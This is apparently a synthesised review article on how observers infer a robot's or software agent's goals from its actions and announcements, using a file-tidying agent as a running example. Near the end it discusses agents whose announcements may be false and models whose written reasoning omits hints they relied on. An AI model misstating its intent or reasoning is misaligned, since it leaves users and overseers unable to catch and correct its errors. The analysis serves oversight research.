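# Readable intent in software and language-model agents

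## Readable intent in robots and in software agents

Readable intent is how well a person watching an agent can tell what it is trying to do. Roboticists have studied it for more than a decade, mostly with robot arms that reach for objects on a table. The same question now arises for software agents, which are programs that act on files, websites and code for a user.

A user might ask such an agent to tidy a shared drive. The agent lists the contents of the top folder, sorts them by date, looks into a few old documents and selects two hundred files that nobody has touched for three years. Even after watching every step, the user cannot tell whether the agent is about to archive the files or delete them, because both goals fit the steps so far and the instruction to "tidy". The example is realistic, since the agent in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) works with a remote browser,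 a terminal and connectors to services such as Google Drive.

### Legibility, predictability and explicability

Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's goal from what it has done so far. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate it with a robot hand reaching for one of two objects, red and green. If the hand swings out to one side, away from the red object, an observer can tell early on that it is going for the green one. They measure legibility using the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing only part of the motion. They average this probability along the path, giving more weight to early moments because almost any motion reveals its goal near the end.

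The calculation needs an observer model, an assumption about how a person interprets the agent's actions. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so they consider a goal less likely when the robot's path so far would be an inefficient way to reach it. The sideways swing works because it is a poor route to the red object. One can score a series of discrete actions, such as clicks and commands, on the same principle.

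Predictability runs in the opposite direction. The observer already knows the goal, and the robot's actions are predictable to the extent that they match what the observer expects. For the green object, the predictable motion is a straight reach. But when the two objects are close together, a straight reach looks much the same for either of them until late in the movement, so the most predictable motion can be rather illegible. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People write clearly when someone else has to read the page, but in a diary they fall back on their usual scrawl, which a friend would expect to find there.

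Explicability is how closely an agent's plan matches the plan an observer would expect, given the observer's own picture of the agent and the task. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, imagine a person who wants a robot to darken a room. The robot could lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort. The person knows the goal but is still baffled, because they don't know that the robot has trouble moving. Zhang and colleagues have the robot minimise the cost of its plan plus a penalty for departing from the expected one. A large enough penalty makes the robot lower the blinds instead of breaking the bulbs, even if it reaches them slowly.

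An explicable plan can still be hard to predict. The blinds and the light switch are both reasonable choices, and the person does not know which one the agent will use. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) stress this point in *Explicability?*, a taxonomy they wrote because researchers were using these terms in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. Their own usage also differs a little. They call a plan predictable if its opening leaves few possible continuations, and they treat "transparency" as another word for legibility. Transparency is more useful as a broader term for how far an agent discloses its state, reasons and expected outcomes, through any channel.

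On the shared drive, the agent's behavior isn't legible to the user, who can't tell that it is archiving. If they knew that, predictable behavior would let them foresee which folder comes next. Explicability would be low if the agent downloaded every file and uploaded it again into the archive, perhaps because its connector has no "move" command and the user doesn't know about that limitation.

### Evidence from people and robots

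Dragan and Srinivasa tested their definitions on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a human arm or a two-armed robot named HERB reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct guesses, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would score about 2.5. The other viewers rated how well each motion matched their expectation. The theory failed here for HERB, because viewers did not find the straight reach any more expected than the curved one. Five people interviewed afterwards each imagined a different movement. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

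So an observer model that looks sensible can be wrong about actual observers even for a tabletop reach, which is the easy case. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a designer of robot motion can usually assume that people expect short paths. Tasks such as tidying a drive offer no such default, and people's expectations of them vary widely.

Past a certain point, exaggerating the curve of the motion made viewers more likely to think that the robot was pursuing neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the planner may depart from the expected path.

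Guessing goals from a video is some way from working alongside a robot. In 2015 Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people put together tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour, which meant working out early which cup the robot was after. Everyone did the task with three kinds of motion, in balanced order:

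- functional motion, which reaches the cup without collisions and has no other aim;
- predictable motion, the direct reach;
- legible motion, which bends away from the wrong cup.

All movements took the same time. Only the third of the four orders counted. For that order, the two remaining cups stood close together and further from the robot.

Participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were much slower with functional motion than with either. The gain from legible motion was smaller over the whole order. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference in total time was not significant (p = .27). This may be because some participants who had guessed correctly hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure, as seen in the video recordings. Twelve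 of the 18 preferred legible motion.

The comparison between legible and predictable motion is more reliable than those involving functional motion, because the experimenters deliberately chose the least legible of a small set of generated movements for the functional condition, which probably widens its gap to the other two. Legible motion gave no advantage on the first order, where the cups stood far apart, so its benefit seems confined to ambiguous situations. Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, apparently because it made their job easier. But when 16 other people watched the movements online without having to infer a goal, about 70% picked the direct reach as the one they had expected. Asking people what they expected is therefore a poor measure, and timing their correct guesses is a better one.

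### Assistance games

Legible motion let the tea makers start their own half of the work sooner, but the user of the shared drive needs a chance to object before the files are gone. The theory of assistance games explains why that chance depends on readable intent. Hadfield-Menell et al. (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is.

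In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human wants to build one of two block shapes, A or B, and a robot has to infer which. The first block is the same for both shapes, so it carries no information. Later the human can place a block at the side, which is the only good move for A and one of two equally good moves for B. A robot that treats this as an ordinary building move will count it as twice as likely under A, and will update its probability for A from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). A starting probability of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the robot goes on to build B. The same happens from any starting value below one third. The human's other move, placing a block on top, would show that they want B. A human who wants A then has no move that stops the robot from building the wrong shape, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible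 in the short term.

Their remedy is for the human to choose moves partly for what they signal, and for the robot to interpret them as signals. The human's best move then depends on what the robot currently takes the goal to be. In the mathematical model, the human can calculate the robot's belief because both players know the initial probabilities and see every move. The user of a file-tidying agent cannot do this, because they do not know which reading of "tidy" the agent started from or what it inferred from the folder names. Unless they can see what the agent has misunderstood, they cannot correct it.

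The human with the blocks could know exactly what the robot had got wrong and still have no move that would correct it. A user who can type "do not delete anything" to a software agent is much better placed, provided they realise in time that they need to.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people act differently when they can see a machine's guess. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that a person steers while the robot guesses the target and helps. In half of the trials, a display showed the probability the robot assigned to each object. With the display, the 25 online participants let go of the controls more readily, and the 10 who operated a real arm needed fewer joystick inputs. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people intervene more when the robot has the wrong target and let go when it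 has the right one. However, the statistics they report for these two experiments are about reduced effort, so there is less support for the claim that people intervene more when the robot is wrong, which matters most for correction.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) applied assistance games to software. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-based environment without knowing the design. A standard reinforcement-learning method built houses easily when given the design but struggled without it. The paper describes assistance games as a poorly studied way to train AI assistants. They are better as a model of the user's predicament than as an account of how current agents work internally.

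### The agent loop and what the user sees

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and carries it out with software tools. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes the rest of the program as ordinary logic that manages the actions, tracks the state of the run and communicates with tools and outside services.

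The loop for the shared drive works roughly as follows. The program gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a request to list a folder. The program executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the list of files, reasons again and makes another call, until it writes a closing message instead. In a computer-use agent, which operates a browser or desktop, the results are screenshots and the calls are clicks and keystrokes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, accordingly counts actions such as web searches and running code as part of an agent's behaviour, along with its final text.

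Users normally see a trace, an often heavily condensed record of the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots. In early 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent Claude Code to display lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of the file names, which users could still see with a keyboard shortcut. bcherny, posting online as one of the tool's makers, explained that the first version could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas the newer model often worked for hours or days, and users did not want to "drown in a sea of log output". Some developers objected, including one in Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* who valued the names because seeing what the tool was reading helped catch mistakes early. By May, the latest versions no longer displayed the model's running reasoning either, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow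 uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report.

Both sides have a point, since a log of several thousand lines can hide the decisive step as effectively as a summary that omits it. People who stand next to a robot arm see its whole path, but the designer of a software agent's interface decides what goes into "the part seen so far". The same run can therefore be legible in one product and illegible in another. For example, "Read 3 files" fits almost any goal, while a display that names the files may fit only one.

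It is unclear how much of the robot evidence still applies to software agents given this difference. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether findings about the external displays of self-driving cars hold even for household robots. A program that sorts files differs from a robot arm more than a household robot differs from a self-driving car.

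### Two senses of legibility

Writers on AI governance also use "legibility", but in a different sense. In its section on the legibility of agent activity, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) argues that the more users know about an agent's actions and internal reasoning, the more easily they can notice that something has gone wrong and step in, during the run or afterwards. It suggests showing users the agent's written reasoning, the inputs it receives from tools and other agents, and a ledger of its actions. It also warns that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out, and that this reasoning may grow too long for anyone to follow. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls for a legible account of the agent's entire trajectory, including why it called on another agent, involved a human or changed course after a failure. Legibility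 in this sense goes beyond auditability, because the record must let an auditor reconstruct what happened and also make sense to the people concerned.

This is close to transparency, which researchers on human–machine interaction often divide into layers. Legibility in the roboticists' sense is narrower and concerns what an observer infers from behaviour, how soon, and whether the inference is right. An experimenter can therefore measure it by timing observers' guesses and counting the correct ones. Transparency and legibility overlap when an observer catches an agent pursuing the wrong goal, which OpenAI lists among the benefits of visible reasoning.

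An agent can largely meet the governance demand without making its intent readable. Suppose the agent on the shared drive keeps a ledger of four hundred accurate entries, one for each folder it opened and each date it compared. A user who had read almost all of them might still not know whether the agent would delete the files. If the agent instead began by creating an empty folder named "Archive", that one action would give the user a far better clue without any explanation, although the agent could still go on to delete the files.

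## Inferring an agent's goal from its software actions

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, puts a number on how much that empty "Archive" folder should change the user's mind. Every goal the agent might have starts with a prior probability, which stands for what the user believed before the agent did anything. Each action then multiplies this probability by a likelihood, the chance that an agent with that goal would take that action in that situation:

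P(goal | actions so far) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | goal) × … × P(action *t* | goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, one rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the user gives archiving and deleting a probability of 0.5 each. The agent needs a list of the files for either goal, so listing them is equally likely under both and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Then the agent creates the folder. Say an archiving agent would do this with probability 0.8 and a deleting agent with probability 0.1, perhaps to keep a few files it was unsure about. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.05, so the probability of archiving rises to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89.

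For a sequence of separate steps, the early-weighted average that measures legibility becomes:

Legibility = Σ *w*ₜ P(true goal | actions 1 to *t*) / Σ *w*ₜ

For a motion that lasts *T* seconds, Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the weight *T* − *t*, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses it. With separate steps, this would give the last action no weight, so *T* − *t* + 1 works better. For example, an agent might take four steps before it changes any file: it lists the top folder, sorts the contents by date, opens a few old documents and creates the archive folder. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If only creating the folder is informative, the user's belief after each step is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.89, and the sequence scores 0.54. An agent that takes the same four actions but creates the folder first scores 0.89.

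All this assumes a user who reads the commands and shares the designer's assumptions. The same action leaves other users with quite different beliefs:

| User | Archiving, before | Likelihood if archiving | Likelihood if deleting | Archiving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the command | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| Sees only "Ran 1 command" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Reads it, but expected a deletion | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
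| Reads it, but thinks the folder may hold files awaiting deletion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The line "Ran 1 command" would appear whichever goal the agent had, so a user who cannot read the command still gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The user who expected a deletion still thinks deletion slightly more likely than archiving, even though the action is eight times as likely if the agent's goal is archiving.

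### Scoring one action at a time

An average over a whole sequence suits a planner that can work out every step in advance, but an agent that must react to tool results needs a score for the next action alone. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide an action's likelihood under the true goal by its likelihood under whichever other goal makes it most likely. On the shared drive, this ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for creating the archive folder and 1 for listing files. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, so a positive score points to the true goal, a score near zero means the action reveals little, and a negative score suggests another goal.

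The score is strict because it compares the true goal only with its closest rival. "Tidy" could also mean compressing old files to save space, and an agent with that goal might create an "Archive" folder with probability 0.6. The ratio then drops from 8 to 1.3. A user who mainly fears deletion has still learned a lot, because if the three goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent's goal is deletion falls from a third to 0.07. A designer who cares about one dangerous misreading might therefore do better to compare the true goal with that misreading alone.

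Liu and colleagues' robot, like the arms in Hoegerman and colleagues' experiments, guesses which object a person is steering towards and helps them reach it. At each moment it picks the movement that maximizes progress towards that object plus λ times legibility. The robot has no goal of its own, so it is closer to the shared drive example than a robot reaching for its own cup would be. The agent's "goal" in that example is also its guess at what somebody else wants.

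Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, use a related score for tasks made of separate decisions with uncertain outcomes. For each candidate goal they first calculate *Q*, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the action and then does its best. The action's legibility is

exp(β*Q* for the true goal) / Σ exp(β*Q* for each candidate goal)

where β sets how sharply differences in *Q* count. They use this score as the agent's reward in an otherwise ordinary planning problem, so that existing methods can find a route that is legible as a whole. The score depends only on the current situation and action. That saves a great deal of computation. In mazes, an older method that tracked the observer's changing belief failed to produce an answer within two hours in 40 to 60% of most tests, whereas the new one always succeeded. But the score takes no account of what the observer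 has already learned, so an agent may go on signalling a goal that the user understood five steps ago.

### Legible plans from standard planners

These methods need a value for every action under every goal. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, get by with ordinary planning programs. Such a program reads a description of a task in PDDL, a standard language that lists the facts that can hold ("the folder exists") and the actions available, each with its preconditions and effects. It then searches for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Their procedure has four steps:

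1. The planner produces many different plans for the true goal, up to 200 of them.
2. For each opening of each plan, and for each candidate goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan overall and the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far. The first cost divided by the second shows how sensible those actions are for that goal.
3. A formula turns these ratios into the observer's probabilities for the goals.
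4. Each plan gets a score for how close the observer comes to certainty about the true goal, averaged over all steps, minus a penalty for length. The best score wins.

The planner itself needs no modification, because small edits to the task description force it to include the observed actions.

Persiani and Hellström also separate the agent's picture of the task from the picture that the observer believes the agent has. In their example, a rescue robot explores a building while a commander follows its position on a map. The building contains obstacles, but the commander assumes that the robot faces none. The robot therefore works out its legibility on an empty map, and its legible route crosses obstacles to stay away from rooms that the commander might mistake for its destination. A software agent would similarly have to estimate which permissions, tools and files the user thinks it has.

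They tested the method on nine standard planning problems, each with four candidate goals and a simulated observer. Without a length penalty, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest plan and 2.09 times as long. With a small penalty, they were 1.16 times as legible and 1.36 times as long, and a larger penalty removed nearly all of the gain along with the extra length. Results varied widely between problems. In a kitchen task, plans became 43% more legible with 26% more steps. In a block-stacking task, they grew to six times the shortest length because the planner found loops of actions that kept raising the score. An agent on a shared drive, given a crude reward for legibility, might likewise create and remove folders over and over.

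Some of the simulated observers missed a share of the actions or saw actions without their details, as a user does when a display shows only "Read 3 files". In a delivery task, the legible plan's advantage shrank from 3.08 times to 1.15 times when the observer missed 80% of this information. In an intrusion-detection task, it grew slightly, from no advantage to 1.16 times. Persiani and Hellström suspect that missing information matters less in tasks with actions specific to one goal, but they found its effect hard to predict.

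### Results with people and with simulated teammates

Faria and colleagues tested their maze method on 150 people online. Each participant watched ten videos of a robot heading for one of six coloured areas and stopped each video when they thought they knew which one. They named the right area in 85% of cases when the robot moved legibly and in 70% when it took the most efficient route, so the efficient route was already fairly readable, even with six possible destinations. Participants took an average of 15.67 seconds with legible movement and 18.22 seconds with efficient movement, but a wrong answer counted as the full length of the video, so part of the difference reflects accuracy rather than speed. Confidence was only slightly higher with legible movement, at 6.08 compared with 5.78 on a seven-point scale.

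Liu and colleagues tested a case that is harder for ordinary assistance, in which two targets lie in almost the same direction. Twenty people steered a dot on a screen, and halfway through each trial the program paused so they could say which target they thought the robot had inferred. Without legible motion they were right in 54% of trials, hardly better than chance. With it they were right in 96% or 99%, depending on the weight λ. Participants rated the higher weight as more intuitive but not more collaborative, as some found the robot too assertive. When 15 people used a real arm, legible help reduced their steering effort by 27% but made the task 12% longer, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. For safety reasons, the researchers did not pause the real arm to ask about its goal, so the evidence on inference comes from the screen trials.

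They also didn't examine what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They suspect that a legible, forceful movement could then make the mistake more obvious but also harder for the user to override. On a shared drive, only the first effect seems likely, because a wrongly named folder doesn't physically resist the user.

Legible behaviour has also helped artificial teammates. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025), a leader knows the order in which a pair of agents must collect items on a grid, and a follower has to infer the next item from the leader's moves. Neither can pick up an item alone. With a legible leader, teams finished in significantly fewer steps on five of seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two. The follower recognised each item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger grids and up to one step sooner on the smaller ones. For the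 smallest grid, the paper calls the difference significant at p = 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The results were weaker when the pair hunted prey that ran away. On the smallest grid, a legible leader cut the hunt from about 113 steps to 90, but on the two larger grids it made no difference to the total. The paper's explanation is that a leader who uses moves to signal gives the prey time to regroup. The experiments also favour legibility because the follower is a program that draws its conclusions by a Bayesian method much like the one the leader's score assumes, and human users may not reason that way.

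### Costs and habits that observers do not share

Legible motion depends on people's sense of how much extra effort a detour takes a robot arm. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, a goal's probability falls exponentially with the extra effort of reaching it by way of what the agent has already done. If an agent's goal is deletion, creating an archive folder is a detour of one command. If the user counts that command as one unit of effort, the formula gives archiving a probability of 0.73. If they count it as a hundredth of a unit, which is closer to the effort it takes a computer, the probability is 0.50 and the user learns nothing from the folder.

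The ratio used by Persiani and Hellström has a different problem: it gives the folder less weight when deleting takes more commands. If deleting takes four commands, the folder raises the total to five, and with a temperature setting of 0.1, archiving gets a probability of 0.88. If the agent deletes two hundred files one by one, the folder raises the total from 202 commands to 203, and the probability at the same setting is 0.51. A human reader would surely find the folder equally telling in both cases because of its name. Most of the evidence in a software action is in the meaning of words like "Archive", which a count of steps leaves out.

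So the likelihoods would have to come from somewhere else, such as surveys of what users expect or a language model that plays the observer. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models sequences of planning actions and a list of possible goals. In one block-stacking case, a model gave every goal the same likelihood because the actions so far didn't distinguish between them. In another, after block A was placed on S and C on A, the model picked the goal that contained this stack. Both responses are sensible, but they don't establish that the model's likelihoods match those of a particular user.

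Users might also interpret an agent by imagining how they would do the job themselves. Whether this works seems to depend on the level of detail at which they watch. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared computer-use agents with people on the same desktop tasks. At the level of clicks and keystrokes, sighted users' recurring patterns scored 86.2 for similarity to one another, but one agent's patterns scored only 42.8 for similarity to theirs. At the level of methods, such as opening a file or editing a paragraph, the scores were 76.8 and 73.5. Nearly 97% of this agent's runs also ended in the most common final goal among people.

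A trace that lists methods should therefore be easier to read than one that lists clicks, although the study did not test whether people could guess the goal from either. Even at the level of methods, the agents made fewer corrections than people did and often left out side goals such as looking for help or closing spare windows. Such actions probably help an onlooker infer the goal. For example, someone who drags a file into a folder and then drags it back shows that they do not want it there.

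### Open-ended goals

In the experiments with legible robots, the observer chooses among a few possible goals, either two objects or six coloured areas. The method can fail with as few as three. Dragan and Srinivasa note that when three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because any exaggeration would suggest one of its neighbours. The request to tidy a drive can be read in far more ways. The agent might remove duplicates, rename files, sort them by project or do some of each, and Bayes' rule assigns no probability to a goal that the user has not thought of.

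People have trouble describing goals in their own words, even after the actions are complete. In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), two people who worked in language processing read recorded sequences of interface actions, 50 from websites and 50 from Android phones, and described the task behind each. Their descriptions matched the true one more often for the websites. Their descriptions of the phone tasks tended to be too general, often because the goal had already been met. When the task was to turn on Wi-Fi and it was already on, the recording showed only a visit to the settings page, and the readers concluded that the person had wanted to see the Wi-Fi settings. A legible agent might turn Wi-Fi off and on again to show its goal, but that would needlessly interrupt the user's connection.

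The agent may also not have one stable goal to infer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which behaviour can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design test situations, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The Bayesian observer would then treat an odd command as evidence about the goal, even though it might reflect only a slip or a misread file name.

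### Hidden actions and absent observers

A robot arm must move through the space between it and a cup, which lets an observer start inferring its goal before it gets there. Software agents can act without visible intermediate steps, and they seldom choose to show them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents used programs for 93.8% of their work, even for visual jobs such as making slides. A single script can create an archive folder, copy two hundred files into it and delete the originals. The user sees this as one action, and the files have already moved by the time they can use it to update their belief about the agent's goal.

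Software can also run too fast for people to act on what they infer. Liu and colleagues' robot arm needed about ten seconds to reach its target, and Dragan and Srinivasa slowed their videos down so that reaction time would not distort the results. A script that deletes a folder may run in a fraction of a second. Even if its first line makes the goal clear, nobody can act on that information unless the agent pauses.

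Roboticists have faced a mild form of the visibility problem. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that earlier algorithms assumed an observer who sees the robot's full configuration at every moment, whereas real people see it from a particular position. A software designer can solve this by changing the display, provided the user looks at it.

Users are often not watching, since one attraction of a long-running agent is that nobody has to. The usual weights in the legibility score then favor the wrong steps, because a clear first step is worth little to a person who returns after an hour. In Persiani and Hellström's version of the score, a designer can put all the weight on one step. For a file-tidying agent, a natural choice is the last step before anything irreversible, provided the user checks in at that point. The folder-first and folder-last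 sequences then both score 0.89. The order of the steps no longer matters, as long as the clue is still visible in the trace or on the drive itself.

### Software actions that can signal intent

An agent's goal is easier to infer when its actions leave something the user can inspect. For example, the agent can collect files in a staging folder before it does anything final. If it moves two hundred files into a folder named "To delete", the user can see both the goal and the exact files it applies to, and can still take one out. This requires one extra bulk command, or two hundred extra moves if the agent handles the files one at a time. A draft email similarly shows the recipient and the wording before the message is sent. Drafting takes little extra work, but it delays the message until someone reads it.

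In a dry run, a command lists the changes it would make without making them. An archiving agent has hardly any reason to try out a deletion, so a dry run of one gives a very large likelihood ratio in favor of the agent intending to delete. Not every tool offers dry runs, and they require the agent to do part of the work twice. The list can also go out of date if colleagues change the drive before the real run.

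An agent can sometimes choose the order of its steps so that its goal becomes clear sooner. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* gives the example of two people assembling a cabinet. One collects all the pieces of the frame before starting to build, which shows the other that the drawers are left to do. Collecting each piece as needed would reveal the plan much later. Similarly, a coding agent could reveal its goal early by writing the test for a new feature before it edits anything else. This only works where the steps don't depend on one another. For example, an agent tidying a drive may create an archive folder before looking at the files, then find nothing to archive and leave the folder empty.

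Most of these actions add little machine time compared with a 12% longer reach or a 36% longer plan. The larger burden is on the user, who has to open the staging folder or read the output of the dry run. The actions that reveal the most about the agent's goal include text, such as a folder name, a subject line or the title of a test, so they already partly announce what the agent plans to do. This raises the question of which planned actions an agent should announce outright.

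### The missing test with language-model agents

No published study seems to have measured how quickly or how correctly people infer a language-model agent's goal from its actions. The three closest studies each lack something needed to measure this. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues analysed real agents but had no observers, and the readers in *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* interpreted complete recordings of other people's tasks. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a researcher secretly played the agent for 20 users, and the aim was to check a list of design considerations, such as user control and how the agent explains its activities.

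The maze experiment would be easy to adapt. Participants would watch a real agent's trace unfold, stop it once they thought they knew the goal, and describe that goal in their own words, since a list of options would remove much of the difficulty. Half of them would see an agent that stages its changes and puts its most revealing steps first. The experimenters would also need to vary the display, because a summary such as "Ran 1 command" could hide any difference between the two agents.

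## Announcing intent in words

An agent that is about to archive two hundred files can simply tell the user so. "I'm moving 200 old files into a new folder called Archive and won't delete anything" gives in one line what the user could otherwise only guess from the folder, and they can read it before any file moves. Announcements and revealing actions differ in several ways:

| | Revealing actions | Announcements |
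|---|---|---|
| Cost | From one extra command to a much longer plan | A sentence |
| Precision | Make one goal more likely than the others the user has in mind | Can name the goal, the files and the exceptions, or be as vague as "cleaning up" |
| Speed | Reveal the goal only as the work proceeds | Can come before the work starts |
| Reader's effort | The user has to follow the trace or inspect the drive, and know what the commands do | Small for one sentence, large for hundreds |
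| Can it be false? | It can mislead, but it did happen | Yes |

An agent that shows its intent through movement may perform its task less well than one that states it in words. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), Persiani and Hellström simulated an agent that walked through tunnels and earned rewards for stepping on cells of one color. When they made it favor steps that would show an observer which color it was after, its legibility score rose from 0.30 to as much as 0.51, but the rate at which it got through without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. An agent that announced its color could have kept to its original route.

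The reader's effort depends on how much the agent announces. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' traces as long, often messy text not designed for people to read. Announcing every step makes them longer. Li and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount to the user. Someone who knows the task well can infer intent from small cues, while a newcomer needs reasons and next steps. When time is short, too much information can make people perform worse.

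### Choosing what to announce

The Mirror Agent Model gives an agent a way to choose. The agent has a model of itself, which covers its beliefs, its goal, its plan and what it could say about the plan. Its observer model is a copy of this model with different probabilities, because the user is unsure which goal and plan the agent has. Persiani and Hellström use a copy because an agent generally cannot know how the user really thinks about it. The agent then takes four steps:

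1. It looks up the probability that the observer model gives to its true plan and beliefs. The lower this is, the further apart the two models are.
2. It calculates how telling the user about each planned action would change that probability.
3. If it has room to mention *N* actions, it compares every possible set of *N* and picks the set that raises the probability most.
4. It states the chosen actions in the order in which it will carry them out.

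The information gained from an announcement *o* is

log P(*o* | true plan) − log Σ P(plan) P(*o* | plan)

where the sum runs over every plan the user considers possible, and all the probabilities come from the observer model. An announcement scores well if it fits the true plan and few others.

Suppose the user thinks the agent on the shared drive is equally likely to archive, delete or compress the old files. Each goal has one plan, and all three plans have the same number of steps. An agent that narrated its plan from the beginning would start with "I will list the top folder". This fits all three goals, so the probability of archiving stays at a third and the gain is zero. "I will create a folder called Archive" fits archiving and compressing, which raises the probability to a half, a gain of 0.58 bits. "I will move the old files into it" fits only archiving, which makes the user certain,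 a gain of 1.58 bits.

Comparing every set of actions takes a lot of computation as plans get longer. A ten-step plan contains 120 sets of three actions, and a two-hundred-step plan contains more than 1.3 million. An agent that moves files one at a time would have to group its steps first.

In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), Persiani and Hellström tried the method on standard planning problems with four possible goals. The most informative actions directly brought about part of the goal and usually came near the end of the plan. Actions that showed what the agent believed about its situation were the next most informative. Announcing the plan backwards was consistently more informative than announcing it forwards, as most earlier systems did.

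Ten people then worked through 12 scenarios on a screen. In each one, a warehouse robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, and it announced its plan one action at a time. After each announcement, participants picked the robot's goal from three options or said they didn't know. When the most informative actions came first, 85% of answers were right after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. Participants reached that accuracy after half the plan when it was announced backward, and after almost all of it when it was announced forward. In one scenario, the informative order began with "I will grab a red circle", while the forward order began with the robot navigating to the central corridor.

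This study is small and used only three goals, so it mostly confirms that people understand a plan sooner if they hear its outcome first. Still, language-model agents tend to give the outcome last, because the model writes a few words before each tool call and so describes its plan in order. The warehouse robot also had a finished plan, whereas an agent that has just opened a shared drive may not know yet whether it will find anything to archive. It can announce its goal at that point, but it can give only a provisional outcome.

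### Cheap talk

The Mirror Agent Model cannot represent a false announcement. Its formula gives any action outside the plan a score of minus infinity, and the simulated observer believes everything the agent announces. Real users have less reason to believe an agent's announcements, because it can write "archive" even when it is about to delete.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that anyone can send freely and nobody can verify. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) summarizes the classic prediction that these messages become vaguer as the sender's interests move further from the receiver's. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) tested a robot that talked to its human partner. Commands about what to do worked best and did not reduce the partner's trust in the robot, but many participants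 doubted the robot's statements about why it was behaving as it did.

A message that takes no effort to send can still be informative. As with an action, how much it tells the user depends on how likely it would be if the agent had a different plan. Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to archive or delete, and an agent that plans to archive always says so. If an agent that plans to delete would say the same thing one time in fifty, the announcement raises the probability of archiving from 0.5 to 0.98. If it would do so half the time, the probability rises only to 0.67, and if it always would, the user learns nothing. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how well agents' words match what they do. Researchers have measured this for agents' stated reasons, their stated decisions and their reports of finished work.

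### Stated reasons

Faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's account of its reasons matches what actually produced its action. Most of the evidence concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews early experiments that planted a hint in the question and checked whether the model mentioned using it. A misleading order of answer options often misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their explanations never mentioned the order. When experimenters inserted an answer into the prompt, the later reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

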